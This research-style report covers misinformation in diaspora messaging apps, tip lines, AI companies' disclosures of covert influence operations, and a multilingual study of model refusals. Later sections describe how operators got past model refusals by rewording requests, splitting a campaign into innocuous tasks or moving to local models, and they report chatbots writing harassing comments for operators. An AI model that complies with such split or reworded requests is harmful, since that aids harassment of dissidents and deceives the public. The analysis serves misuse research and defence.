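Most people join family chats to keep in touch, but political news reaches them there too. *I Don't Even Watch News (Voluntarily) on WeChat* (Mimizuka, Glover and colleagues, 2026) draws on 61 interviews with Chinese, Indian and Mexican Americans in Texas. The interviewees did not go to messaging apps for news but came across plenty of it, including false stories. The false stories often frustrated them, but they felt they could not leave because their communities depended on the apps. The researchers call this "socially-compelled" exposure. Leaving a group chat is harder than unfollowing an account on X because it may mean missing family news, such as a cousin's wedding plans.

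Interviews can explain how this happens but not how common it is. The best source on that is *Talking Politics on WhatsApp* (Riedl, Ozawa and colleagues, 2022), which reports an April to June 2022 survey of 1,544 WhatsApp users in the United States, with results for Cuban, Indian and Mexican Americans. Overall, 47% said they rarely or never received false or misleading information on the app, and 16.2% said they often or always did.

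| Survey answer | Cuban Americans | Indian Americans | Mexican Americans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Often or always discussed political issues on WhatsApp | 20.6% | 19.9% | 32.2% |
| Often or always received false or misleading information there | 11.9% | 18.9% | 16.8% |
| Had read there that voter fraud helped Joe Biden win in 2020 | 41.1% | 24.9% | 35% |

Cuban Americans were the least likely to report frequent false information but the most likely to have read the false claim about voter fraud. About a third of them thought the claim was definitely or probably true. People who believe a claim will not report it as false, so surveys like this probably undercount misinformation most where it is most convincing. Part of the gap could also come from people who read the claim only once, or in a message that debunked it.

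The survey took place before the release of ChatGPT, so it is no guide to how many messages AI now writes.

### Why people trust relatives and rarely correct them

Katlyn Glover, one of the Texas researchers, told NextShark that people were less likely to check information when it came from family or friends. A 2022 PolitiFact article described the same reaction among Spanish speakers, who wondered why an aunt or cousin would lie to them. These relatives usually aren't lying, but they may know nothing about the account that first published the story, so their honesty is no evidence of its accuracy. An operator who gets them to forward an article benefits from trust he could not have earned himself.

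Respondents to the 2022 survey most often blamed strangers for false information on WhatsApp, but 31.9% of Indian Americans said family members shared it and 25.5% said close friends did.

Mimizuka and colleagues found that close ties in family, friend and community groups discouraged people from correcting misinformation, and that some people censored their own political conversations. Age differences can make correcting someone more awkward, as Splice reported of young Taiwanese. Faris Ibrahim, a 28-year-old in Washington, told PBS that his mother forwarded messages to his Sudanese family's WhatsApp group every day. He associated the habit with older generations, and his family had begun to call dubious claims "WhatsApp news". A joke like that lets a son express doubt without contradicting his mother in front of the group, but it leaves her claim unanswered.

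These chats are valuable to their members, partly because outsiders cannot see them. Trauthig and Woolley (2025), in *On WhatsApp I say what I want*, used 71 interviews to describe how diaspora communities in the United States talk in groups hidden by the apps' design and by language. Much of the talk is humour, pictures and video. A monitor who obtained a screenshot might not know whether it showed a sincere rumour or a family joke.

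### Public groups as a substitute

Since researchers cannot enter private chats uninvited, many study public groups, which anyone can join. *Taking the power back* combined 12 interviews with 450,300 messages from Telegram, a messaging app with searchable public groups. The interviewees led organisations serving Chinese, Arab, Indian, Colombian and Argentinian communities. Several believed political actors tested false stories in private chats before publishing them on open platforms.

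The messages were posted in 24 public groups between July 2020 and December 2021. The researchers found the groups through the leaders' tips about who was spreading misinformation, then used software to sort the messages into 20 topics based on which words appeared together. The topics included election fraud, Joe Biden and COVID-19 vaccines, which supports the leaders' account of what people in these groups were discussing. Many of the messages linked to YouTube.

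The sample does not show that anyone was testing stories. To show this, the researchers would have needed to find a story that appeared in a private chat before it appeared on an open platform, along with some sign that its author had watched the reaction. The sample also cannot show how common misinformation was, because the researchers chose groups already known for spreading it. All 24 groups were aimed at Latin American communities, so the messages are not evidence for what the Chinese, Arab and Indian leaders had described.

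The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas (DDIA), a non-profit, now runs a much larger monitoring project. By December 2025 it covered 3,300 public WhatsApp and Telegram groups with more than 702,000 participants, according to *Traveling conspiracy theories* (2026), an investigation by Factchequeado, a fact-checking organisation for Latinos in the United States. The software, Palver, uses the area codes of participants' phone numbers to estimate where they are, and does not identify them. A Venezuelan in Miami who has kept her Caracas number would therefore be counted as being in Venezuela. According to DDIA's *Maduro Arrested, Power Shifts, and Messaging Apps Explode* (2026), it normally concentrates on Spanish-dominant groups in which at least 30% of the numbers are from the US. Most members of a group may therefore live elsewhere.

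The project is useful for following stories about elections in the homeland. In the week before Ecuador's presidential vote in April 2025, DDIA found at least 490 different messages in 109 groups that questioned the process or focused on ideological divisions and alleged foreign influence. DDIA estimated that the messages could have reached about three million Spanish speakers in the United States, more than four times the number of participants in all 3,300 groups. Factchequeado does not explain the difference, and the message count is safer to use than the estimate of readers.

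DDIA's founder, Roberta Braga, cautioned that conspiracy theories were scarce in the groups in 2025. Since DDIA chooses groups that actively share political and partisan material, ordinary family chats may contain even fewer.

Researchers in India have gained better access to private chats by asking people to donate them. *Structural Dynamics of Harmful Content Dissemination on WhatsApp* (2025) used more than 5 million messages from 5,953 groups, donated by 3,500 people in Uttar Pradesh. The donation tool accepted only groups with more than five participants and a minimum level of activity. Donors may also withhold their most embarrassing chats. Even so, a similar project among emigrants would give a much better picture of family groups than another collection of public groups.

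### AI-generated items in diaspora groups, 2025 and 2026

The clearest documented case followed the US capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026. DDIA's *Tracking the Venezuela Conversation in U.S. and Venezuela WhatsApp and Telegram Groups* (2026) examined 4,000 different posts in more than 175 public WhatsApp groups with US or Venezuelan numbers. In the first 12 hours, people shared AI-generated pictures of Maduro alongside a photograph of him in a Nike sweatsuit.

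Braga told Varela (2026), in *The Polarizing Narratives of Venezuela as Told Through Messaging Apps*, that fake pictures of Maduro in custody had spread online before there was evidence of his capture, and that many looked like clickbait. She said DDIA had found few clear-cut lies in the messaging groups in the first hours. PolitiFact (2026) identified other AI-generated images and videos from the days after the capture, some of which showed a Venezuelan flag with the wrong number of stars. It traced one video to a TikTok account that had posted other AI-generated clips.

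The Maduro pictures show that AI-generated political content reached groups with members in the United States. DDIA did not establish who made them or why, so they are not evidence of an influence operation. They depicted a real event, which makes them less misleading than an invented promise by a candidate.

Other examples are hard to find. None of the bulletin headlines listed in DDIA's *WhatsApp and Telegram Watch* from December 2023 to February 2026 is about AI-generated content. The headlines may miss some cases, though, since the one for the Venezuela bulletin does not mention the fake pictures. Ordinary campaign material is easier to document. In 2025 a Hindu American group circulated a flyer in WhatsApp groups announcing that Andrew Cuomo, a candidate for mayor of New York, would attend a religious festival. New Lines Magazine reported on the flyer but did not describe it as AI-generated.

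The short list of cases is reasonable evidence that few fake photographs went viral in public groups, because DDIA would have a good chance of noticing one shared in hundreds of them. The list is much weaker evidence about AI-written text. DDIA would have almost no chance of noticing an AI-written paragraph in a family chat with 12 members, and even in a public group, monitors who sort messages by subject might file the paragraph under "election fraud" without asking who wrote it.

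In 2024, Garimella's *Generative AI and Political Discourse* looked specifically for AI-generated content in more than 2,000 viral items from WhatsApp groups in rural India and found very little, mainly images and videos. The study did not look at emigrants, and image and video tools have improved greatly since then.

### LINE and elections in Taiwan

The best evidence about LINE concerns voters in Taiwan, not Taiwanese emigrants. On 9 January 2024, four days before the presidential election, accounts on X, Facebook and TikTok released an altered campaign video of Lai Ching-te, the governing Democratic Progressive Party's candidate. Someone had used AI to change his voice and lip movements so that he seemed to admit to having an illegitimate child. Hundreds of Facebook accounts and groups shared it. According to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *AI-Generated Disinformation in the 2024 Taiwan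 Presidential Election* (2025), similar videos appeared on LINE, where users reported them to Cofacts, a volunteer fact-checking project.

The reports to Cofacts are good evidence that the videos reached LINE, but they do not show how many chats received them. The political scientist Austin Wang, who investigated the case for the foundation, found that public interest in the rumour rose sharply after the mass release. Supporters of Lai's opponents also rated him more negatively afterwards, although overall public opinion did not change significantly. Comparing ratings before and after 9 January cannot fully separate the effect of the videos from that of other events in the last days of the campaign.

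AI-generated clips appeared again during Taiwan's 2025 recall votes, in which voters decided whether to remove sitting legislators. The fact-checking group FactLink found clips a few seconds long that attacked recall campaigners with strong emotion and no text or story. Its head of investigations, Mary Ma, said in TaiwanPlus' *The Impact of AI-Generated Influence Operations on Taiwan’s Democracy* that the clips appeared mostly on Facebook Reels. They are therefore weak evidence about LINE. Watermarks showed that most came from Chinese AI tools, but FactLink could not establish that China had organised them. Ma added that people shared clips they knew were AI-generated because they liked the message.

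Researchers at National Taiwan University and Academia Sinica, a research institute, ran an experiment to find out what makes a LINE group vulnerable, as part of an October 2025 survey with 2,755 valid responses (Sung, 2026, *Taiwan’s 2025 misinformation survey*, Taiwan FactCheck Center). They described groups that differed in membership, topic, political orientation, sources of information, moderation and size. By varying these features together, they could estimate how much each one affected people's judgement of the risk.

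Moderation mattered most to respondents, who thought groups with active administrators or a way of checking facts were less likely to spread false information. They were also warier of groups made up of strangers. The experiment measured these impressions, not the spread of real messages, so it does not show that appointing an administrator would reduce misinformation. A contributor to Tech Policy Press has argued for giving administrators of immigrant WhatsApp groups better tools against disinformation. That seems more promising for church groups than for family groups, where the administrator may be unwilling to delete an older relative's post.

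Before the local elections of 28 November 2026, investigators found much more AI-generated material in Taiwan, but again mostly where they could search for it. *九合一選舉倒數！BBC、《報導者》揭中國利用AI深偽技術介選台灣* (洪, 2026) summarised an investigation by BBC Verify and the Taiwanese outlet The Reporter, which found more than 500 fake videos attacking the DPP, with tens of millions of views across social media since May 2025. One video put the face of Puma Shen, the party's candidate for mayor of Taipei, on a man taking drugs. The journalists linked the network behind the videos to China partly through a Chinese company, the use of simplified characters and posting during office hours.

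Officials also concentrated on open platforms. They reported nearly 2,700 suspected Chinese accounts on Threads to its owner, Meta, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan tells Meta thousands of China-linked accounts seek to influence elections* (2026). After the vote, 林 (2026) reported in *選舉期間警受理假訊息316案 移送188件、多集中FB與Threads* that police had taken on 316 cases of election falsehoods, mostly on Facebook and Threads, and had also found 21 deepfakes, 13 of which involved election law.

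Taiwan's National Security Bureau counted more than 2.5 million pieces of "disputed or false" information from China in the first nine months of 2026, about 48% more than before, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan security agency flags rise in Chinese disinformation ahead of local elections* (2026). The total does not show how many items were AI-generated, and a disputed claim may be true.

Radio Free Asia's *Taiwan steps up AI defenses as China election interference fears grow* pointed out that closed LINE groups are less visible to officials and fact-checkers. These figures therefore do not show that LINE had less false content than Facebook.

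Jao (2026) reports in *China's Disinformation Operations in Taiwan Are Changing with AI* that a Chinese content farm left part of an AI prompt in a published post. The prompt asked for an article of up to 500 words, rewritten in traditional Chinese characters for a Taiwanese audience. The publisher deleted the line within two minutes, but Wang's team found it in the post's editing history. A reader who received the corrected text on LINE would not have had this clue that AI was involved.

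Taiwanese emigrants could receive the same articles and videos from relatives at home, but these investigations did not measure whether they did. There are also fewer emigrant votes to influence. In the 2024 presidential election, citizens living abroad had to return to Taiwan to vote in person. Local elections require registered residence in the district, which many long-term emigrants no longer have. Emigrants may still discuss the candidates with parents who can vote.

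### How a tip line checks a forwarded message

A tip line is a messaging app account that users can send messages to for fact-checking. Cofacts runs one on LINE through a chatbot. Factchequeado (2026) runs one for Latinos in the United States on WhatsApp and, since March 2026, on Instagram. If the nephew in the earlier example received the false story that Mei Tan will close the weekend language schools, he could forward it to a tip line.

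1. He forwards the message to the tip line. His phone has already decrypted it, so he is sending a copy of something he can read. The service does not gain access to the family chat.
2. Software compares the copy with earlier submissions. It looks for similar wording in texts and compares pictures by their digital fingerprints.
3. If someone has already checked the story, the chatbot can send him the answer at once.
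4. If nobody has, a person looks for a claim that can be checked and compares it with Tan's speeches and manifesto. At Cofacts, volunteers write the replies, which later users can also receive.
5. The nephew reads the answer and decides whether to post it in the family chat.

The family's chat stays encrypted, but the copy the nephew sends to the service is no longer private to the family. The service has only what he sends, which may not include where the story came from or how many other families have received it.

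AI rewriting could hide copied WeChat articles from a text search, and it could also make the second step less reliable. Software that compares claims would handle rewritten text better than software that compares words.

Few people use tip lines. In Just Security's *The Spread of Political Propaganda on Encrypted Messaging Apps*, Mariana Olaizola Rosenblat discussed a survey of more than 4,500 messaging app users from a 2024 report she co-wrote on propaganda in the apps. Of those who had seen political content on the apps, at most 7% had ever contacted a tip line, and some of them named services that were not tip lines. Yet 83.4% said they would find one useful. Users have to know that a tip line exists, save its number and remember it when a suspicious message arrives. Olaizola Rosenblat suggested adding a tip line option to the menu beside each message.

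### What tip-line data leave out

Tiplines can still be a good way to find popular rumours. *Tiplines to uncover misinformation on encrypted platforms* compared submissions to a tipline during India's 2019 election with messages in large public WhatsApp groups. Of the items shared more than 100 times in those groups, 67% of images and 23% of texts had also reached the tipline. Among the most-shared tenth of images, about 80% reached the tipline first. Only a quarter of the distinct images sent to the tipline matched anything in the public groups, so some of the rest had probably come from private chats. But the researchers could measure coverage only against public groups, so the share of private rumours that reached the tipline is unknown.

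People have to doubt a message before they ask about it, so the messages they submit are not a random sample of what they receive. For example, a crude fake and a convincing one might each reach 10,000 people. If 5% of readers doubt the crude one, 1% doubt the convincing one, and 7% of the doubters contact a tip line, it will receive 35 reports of the first and 7 of the second. An analyst who relied on those reports would think the crude fake was five times as common. The clips that people in Taiwan shared knowing they were AI-generated might produce no reports, because those people had no reason to ask about them.

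In March 2024, India's Deepfakes Analysis Unit opened a WhatsApp tip line specifically for audio and video that users suspected was AI-generated (World Economic Forum, 2024), so it should have received a higher share of AI content than ordinary chats contain. But Context reported that most of what users flagged had been manipulated by simpler means. This is better evidence that AI fakes were uncommon at the time than the same result from a general tip line would have been, though it concerns India and not its diaspora.

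Accurate answers do not necessarily reach the chats where a rumour is spreading. Kiran Garimella, who conducted the study in rural India, told Context that 40% of the viral content people were forwarding had already been fact-checked many times. The chatbot replies only to the person who asked, and that person may be no more willing than the Texas interviewees to correct family members.

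## What ChatGPT refused and what it produced for covert operators

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has reported since February 2024 on accounts it banned for misuse. Its reports are the best public evidence of what happens when operators working in Chinese or Russian ask a commercial model for help. A company that runs an AI model can see the request behind a false message, while fact-checkers see the message only after someone has received it and doubted it. ChatGPT refused some openly hostile requests, but it also wrote comments and edited reports for the same people.

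### The campaign against Sanae Takaichi

In mid-October 2025, a ChatGPT user with links to Chinese law enforcement asked for help discrediting Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. She had criticised human rights conditions in Inner Mongolia, a region of China. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a six-part plan. In one part, operators would open email accounts in the names of foreign residents of Japan and complain to politicians about Takaichi's views on immigration. In another, they would accuse her of far-right leanings.

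ChatGPT refused to advise on the plan. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, by then under way. The report covered five of the six themes and named a hashtag meaning "right-wing symbiont". OpenAI's investigators found the hashtag on X, Blogspot and Pixiv, a Japanese art-sharing site. ChatGPT did not appear to have generated the posts.

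The refusal may have lowered the quality of the operators' posts. Their first hashtag was not fully idiomatic Japanese, and accounts posting the same pictures in November used a more natural version. One picture had a Chinese title and a Japanese caption. ChatGPT would probably have caught both problems. But the campaign went ahead without it, and the user's account was still open two weeks after the refusal.

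This user mostly asked ChatGPT to edit reports on what the user called "cyber special operations", many of them against Chinese dissidents abroad. In one, operators posed as US immigration officials and warned a dissident, apparently living in the United States, that their public statements had broken the law. In another, operators spread a fake obituary and gravestone photographs of the activist Jie Lijian. OpenAI found posts matching the obituary story, and Voice of America had described the same hoax in 2023. The story about immigration officials is supported only by the user's account.

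### Comments in the voices of Chinese immigrants

The operators behind "Data Center Bandwagon", OpenAI's name for a campaign against US data centres, probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients, according to OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026). They wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese, even when they wanted comments in English. The English comments mostly blamed data centres for higher electricity bills.

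Their second audience was overseas Chinese. The operators posed as Chinese immigrants in the United States, among them students, mothers, clerks and investors. They asked ChatGPT for messages to a YouTuber that would encourage a former Chinese police officer living in the United States to talk about America's "dark side". They could already write Chinese, so ChatGPT would have been useful mainly for writing quickly in many different immigrant voices.

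They also wanted short insults aimed at Li Ying, a dissident known as Teacher Li, but ChatGPT refused to write inflammatory or personal attacks on him. It did write large batches of Chinese comments and articles for "Tech and Tariffs", a second group of accounts in the same report, and some of these were meant to harass Chinese dissidents. A year earlier, it had written Cantonese comments portraying Hong Kong democracy activists, some of them in exile, as criminals or traitors, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025).

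| Operators | Request | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| User linked to Chinese law enforcement | Plan a campaign against Takaichi | Refused |
| Same user | Edit status reports on covert operations | Met |
| "Data Center Bandwagon" | Insult Teacher Li | Refused |
| "Data Center Bandwagon" | Write comments and edit pictures about electricity prices | Met |
| "Data Center Bandwagon" | Polish work reports, extract usernames, remove links | Met |
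| "Tech and Tariffs" | Write Chinese comments, some harassing dissidents | Met |
| "Tech and Tariffs" | Propose a system for monitoring "key persons" online | Partly met, with advice on storing data but none on collecting it |
| Hong Kong campaign, 2025 | Write Cantonese comments attacking activists | Met |

OpenAI did not publish the full prompts, so the reason for the difference is unclear. The model may have changed between 2025 and 2026. ChatGPT may also be more likely to comply when an operator asks for "criticism" than when one asks for insults. For some requests, including the messages to the YouTuber, OpenAI did not report whether ChatGPT complied.

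The refusal to insult Li is evidence that safeguards can work on prompts in Chinese. Nobody sent the same request in both Chinese and English, so the refusal doesn't show whether the safeguards work equally well in both languages. GlobalLies later made that kind of comparison with requests for false articles.

### Why editing and translation get through

OpenAI places tasks such as translation in a "gray zone", where the same request can be innocent or abusive depending on who makes it. For example, a user might give ChatGPT a Chinese document about an online campaign and ask it to improve the writing. That user could be a police officer reporting to a superior, a journalist with a leaked document, or an exile preparing evidence for a court. Refusing all three would mostly hurt people whom the police officer wants to silence.

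An operator can also split a campaign into ordinary requests: a summary of a newspaper article about power prices, then a 30-word comment from a worried mother, then a list of usernames without the links. Each request could come from a student or an office worker. The deception happens outside ChatGPT, when the operator posts the comment from an account that doesn't belong to such a mother.

Operators can also get around a refusal by rewording the request. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an account connected to an Istanbul company that sold an election-manipulation service aimed at Malaysia, with about a thousand fake accounts on X. Claude, Anthropic's model, identified one document as political defamation and refused to continue. The operator proposed milder wording and went on building the same system. Operators can learn from refusals like this which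 words to avoid.

ChatGPT's editing of the Takaichi report is harder to excuse as a grey area, because the report described the campaign that ChatGPT had refused to plan. The model could have recognised the themes if it had access to the earlier exchange, but OpenAI did not say whether it did. Better prose in an internal report probably did little to help the campaign, though, and a second refusal might have driven the user away. OpenAI would then have learned much less, since the editing requests were its main source on the "cyber special operations". Providing the edits in order to gain this information is worthwhile only if somebody at the company reads the requests in time.

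### What investigators can see in an account

Investigators can combine clues that mean little individually. The "Tech and Tariffs" accounts used Simplified Chinese and VPNs, which disguise a user's location, and requested short comments in fixed quantities. One user called the social media accounts a "water army", a Chinese term for coordinated commenters. Someone in the other group had uploaded a report on how to keep Facebook from detecting coordinated accounts. OpenAI then linked the requests to accounts on X by searching online for the generated text.

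Some of the best evidence of covert operations is in the prompts, which readers of the finished posts never see. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes operators who prompted ChatGPT in Russian to write English posts and told it to hide any linguistic signs of where they came from. The posts promoted the "International Burke Institute", a supposed expert community in Israel, and led investigators to its website. ChatGPT had not written the site's articles, and 34 of the 36 that investigators checked were copied from elsewhere. One article contained the phrase "the Svetofor coalition", an apparent machine translation that kept the Russian word for "traffic light" in the nickname of a German government.

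Banning an operator's chatbot account does not remove the operator's other accounts. After OpenAI banned the ChatGPT accounts in its 2025 Hong Kong case, journalists at the Philippine site Philstar found that some of the associated X accounts were still active. According to Anthropic, one operator in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce invented Bengali news for rural viewers.

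OpenAI could also ban the wrong people. An exiled journalist who translates Chinese police documents might use a VPN, write prompts in Chinese and paste in the names of dissidents. Her account could look much like the police officer's to a reviewer who can't read the documents. OpenAI's February and June reports include no figure for mistaken bans. Anyone assessing account-level safeguards outside English would need that figure as well as the number of operations caught.

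### Russian operators and Moldova

ChatGPT also wrote comments about Moldova for operators who supplied material to Rybar, a pro-Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. The operators mostly wrote their prompts in Russian. In August 2025, one of them gave ChatGPT an article that accused Germany of building up a network of influence in Moldova, and asked for a set of comments. The article came from REST Media, an outlet that researchers have linked to Rybar. OpenAI reported no refusal, and three Telegram channels each posted one of the comments with a link to the article.

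Unlike the Chinese attempt to insult Teacher Li, this request did not involve abusing a named person. A press officer promoting a real article might ask for much the same thing. The comments were deceptive because channels with no declared connection to Rybar posted them as their own.

Anthropic found a more direct connection to a Moldovan election. A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, a Russian state-media outlet, used Claude to turn Romanian and Moldovan news into Russian-language articles. The editor also amplified fabricated claims about President Maia Sandu before the parliamentary election of 28 September 2025. One post that matched Claude's output exactly had about 2,000 views. Claude helped an outlet that already had editors and readers work faster.

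Moldova has many voters abroad, but neither company reported that these operators were targeting them. Anyone could have read the Telegram posts, including Moldovans abroad. Without evidence about the intended audience or the actual readers, the two cases are best classed as propaganda about a homeland and are not evidence of a campaign aimed at its diaspora.

Another Russian operation used a diaspora as cover. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, describes a front called the Social Research Center, which claimed to be a platform for research on the Indian diaspora in Latin America. It recruited local staff, who apparently did not know that Russians ran it. The operation mainly sought to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region. OpenAI named the operation "Dark Clark", after the fake persona Mia Clark, in *Disrupting AI-enabled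 “false front” operations* (October 2026).

### How the companies measure reach

OpenAI and Anthropic rate many of these operations on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far an operation spread beyond the accounts and communities where it began. Ben Nimmo devised the scale in 2020 and later co-wrote OpenAI's October 2025 report. The definitions below come from Brookings' *The Breakout Scale*.

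| Category | How far the operation spread | Example and the company's rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform | "Tech and Tariffs" |
| 2 | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one | Cantonese comments on Hong Kong activists; the Malaysian service |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms | Rybar, at the top end; the Burke Institute, at the lower end |
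| 4 | Mainstream media amplified it | A Russian operation that placed articles on African news sites |
| 5 | Celebrities, politicians or other prominent people amplified it | "Dark Clark" |
| 6 | It led to a policy response or other concrete action, or called for violence | None of the operations discussed here |

"Dark Clark" was the first Category 5 operation that OpenAI had disrupted, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), but its operators mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports. Huo (2026), in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, likewise described operatives using it to update their bosses. The operation with the widest reach therefore owed little of that reach to text ChatGPT wrote for the public.

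In the Rybar case, one prompt produced seven tweets, and six different X accounts each posted one. The most popular tweet had over 150,000 views on an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least popular had 57 views on an account with 827 followers. The tweets differed in wording, so the comparison is imperfect, but follower counts explain a gap that large much better than the writing does.

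The Chinese posts drew little recorded engagement. Investigators found versions of the anti-Takaichi video on one YouTube channel. As of late November 2025, none had more than four views, and the most popular picture on Pixiv had 108 views. The user had reported that platforms removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days, so investigators may have missed some of the activity. In another update, the user counted more than 50,000 posts by the unit on over 200 Western platforms. Fewer than 150 of them, or under 0.3%, had received more than 300 shares or comments. An official describing the unit's work had little reason to understate its engagement.

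The scale is a poor fit for diaspora politics. An article that reached every Chinese-speaking voter in one Canadian riding, but only through WeChat, could still be Category 1 because it stayed within one community on one platform. The scale would also miss most of what spreads in private WhatsApp chats.

The scale works even less well for harassment. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that it suits operations that seek to go viral but misses those that can succeed without wide exposure. In one example from the "cyber special operations", operators claimed to have provoked Hui Bo, a critic of the Chinese government, into angry replies on X, and then to have filed thousands of complaints about those replies. They also claimed to have created dozens of accounts that looked like his, a tactic also used in the deepfake campaign against commentators in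 Canada. Investigators found that X had restricted Hui's account and that a search for his name returned the copies, but they could not confirm that the complaints caused the restriction. If the complaints did cause it, the operation needed to influence only X's moderation system.

### Local models and the cases nobody reports

ChatGPT was only one of the tools used in the Chinese police operations. The user claimed that teams in one province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two Chinese open-weight models. OpenAI could not confirm this, and "experimented" may mean anything from a brief trial to daily use. The reports also mentioned using AI to translate, write posts and profile targets, mostly with models running on the operators' own computers. The operations covered over 300 foreign platforms as well as Chinese ones.

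When operators run a model themselves, no company has an account to examine or close. Anthropic has seen some users move to open models after its safeguards or bans became too much trouble, according to Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026). The example is a surveillance system in Mali, which the government eventually ran locally on other models. This is evidence that a government can switch, though surveillance is different from writing posts for emigrants.

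People producing Chinese-language propaganda may find a refusal by ChatGPT especially easy to get around, since Chinese developers build their models to write Chinese well. A refusal would matter more to someone who needs Tibetan, or who lacks the equipment and skill to run a large model. OpenAI said it could not determine why the June operators used an American model. Individual employees may have preferred ChatGPT. In October 2025, the company had described the use of its models by people linked to Chinese government bodies as individual rather than institutional, and its own evidence as a "limited snapshot".

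The published cases are an unrepresentative sample. An operation appears only if its operators used an AI company's model and the company noticed them and chose to write about them. Operators who paste in their work reports are easier to catch than those who ask only for translations. Anthropic describes its published cases as the most notable and novel, not as typical misuse. OpenAI's choice of subjects may also reflect its interests, since its June report concerned attacks on data centres and on OpenAI itself.

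By October 2025, OpenAI had publicly reported on over 40 networks. That total doesn't measure how common such operations are or how often ChatGPT refuses to help them. Calculating a refusal rate would require knowing how many comparable requests ChatGPT received, including those that looked innocent and those from people OpenAI never suspected.

Researchers could get a less skewed sample by starting with the posts. A platform could randomly select Chinese-language posts from diaspora-focused accounts it had removed for coordinated activity, then ask each AI company to search its records for the text. Matches would show which companies' models were used. Posts without a match might have come from a local model or a human writer, or an operator might have edited the model's output before posting it.

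## The GlobalLies experiment on requests for false articles in eight languages

In *To Lie or Not to Lie?*, Khan, Dogan and colleagues (2026) compared how often AI models refused to write the same false news articles in Arabic, English, Farsi, French, Igbo, Nepali, Turkish and Urdu. Their test set, GlobalLies, contains 440 requests in each language. In the first part of the study, the models generally refused more often in English, and more often when the claim concerned the United States. The second part, which covered 195 countries, supported the finding about countries better than the one about languages.

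### Building the prompts

The researchers took false claims from fact-checking sites in the United States, Turkey, Pakistan, Nigeria, Nepal, Iran, Cameroon and the Arab countries. For each region, a team member from that region chose 50 to 60 claims that had spread in 2025 and could do harm if believed. The team rewrote each claim as an instruction to write an article and translated it by hand into all eight languages. They could then ask a model in Nepali for an article about a claim from Pakistan and compare its answer with the one it gave in Urdu.

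The prompts do not state that the claims are false, so they resemble the version of the Mei Tan request in which the operator presents his story as fact. The model has to detect the falsehood itself, and often its training data could not have shown that the claim was false. Llama 3.3, one of the two main models in the study, has a knowledge cutoff of December 2023, more than a year before the claims spread, according to Meta's description of the model, *Llama 3.3 70B Instruct*.

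Writing a requested article is not always wrong. One prompt asks for an article on how Karoline Leavitt, the White House press secretary, said that tariffs are a tax cut for the American people. If she said this, a newspaper could report her words accurately and explain why they were false.

The researchers sent all 3,520 prompts to Llama 3.3 and to OpenAI's GPT-4o. Native speakers on the team marked each answer as "complied" or "refused". They agreed 97% of the time on a trial sample of 100 answers. The labels show whether the model wrote the article, but not whether the article was good enough to publish.

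### Compliance with the original prompts

The language of a request often affected whether a model wrote the false article. GPT-4o wrote 77% of the requested articles based on claims from Cameroon when the researchers asked in English, 93% in French and all of them in Urdu. For claims from Nigeria, Llama's rate rose from 69% in English to 88% in Urdu and 100% in Nepali.

In every language, Llama complied least often with requests for articles about the United States, and GPT-4o showed a weaker version of the same pattern. This may be partly due to the claims themselves, because the American and Nepali prompts cover different stories. Some of the gaps are also tiny. In English, Llama complied with 68% of requests about the United States and 69% of those about Nigeria, and with 50 to 60 claims per region, a single answer changes the rate by about two points.

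Igbo, spoken mainly in Nigeria, was an exception, as GPT-4o complied less often in it than in other languages. Khan and colleagues suggest that the model tends to refuse when its knowledge is poor. If so, it would presumably refuse honest requests in Igbo too, which would make these refusals a poor safeguard.

The exception also complicates the claim that models comply more in lower-resource languages, those with relatively little training text. The researchers compared their rates with each language's share of mC4, a large multilingual web text collection, and found no significant relationship. With only eight languages, they could easily have missed a moderate one. *Evaluation of Multilingual LLMs Personalized Text Generation Capabilities* (2026) provides some independent support for the finding about English. It tested models including Llama, Gemma and Qwen on disinformation, and the English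 texts contained the most refusals and disclaimers, closely followed by the German ones.

Both main models are old. OpenAI (2026) removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, when only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, and will shut it down for developers on 14 January 2027. Meta released Llama 3.3 in December 2024. The results are a poor guide to how ChatGPT would respond to these prompts today, although newer models can still treat countries very differently. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026), the Chinese model DeepSeek explicitly refused 90.3% of English prompts about China and 11.1% of those about foreign countries.

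The Llama results remain more relevant in one respect, because Meta cannot withdraw files that people have already downloaded. The team also tested Qwen2.5, which complied at high rates in most languages and for most regions. The ChatGPT user linked to Chinese police had named it as one of the open-weight models that provincial teams had tried.

### The same claims about 195 countries

The researchers turned the prompts into templates to separate the effect of the country from the effect of the story. For example, a template about a city that has banned women from driving can name a city in any country. They filled the gaps from a list of 6,867 names, including politicians, news agencies and cities, then generated 669,280 answers with Llama because GPT-4o would have cost too much.

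In English, Llama complied with 65.2% of the prompts about Australia, 65.6% of those about the United States and 65.9% of those about the United Kingdom. The rates were 82.0% for Yemen and 83.3% for Eswatini. The templates were the same for every country, so the choice of stories cannot explain the gap. Llama may have more information about Australia, and it would need very little to identify a story about Melbourne banning women from driving as false. If that explains the lower compliance rate, Llama will not be less likely to comply with requests for false stories about a suburban candidate on whom it has no information.

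A few of the filled-in prompts may have been true by accident. Two of the researchers checked 50 of them and agreed that two could be read as true. That share is small enough that the differences between countries still hold.

Khan and colleagues also found lower compliance for countries that score higher on the Human Development Index, a United Nations measure of income, education and life expectancy. In English the relationship was statistically significant but weak. It accounted for about an eighth of the variation between countries, and the predicted compliance rate fell by less than five points as the score rose from 0.4 to 0.95, roughly the range from the poorest countries to the richest. The relationship was not significant in Nepali, Farsi or Urdu.

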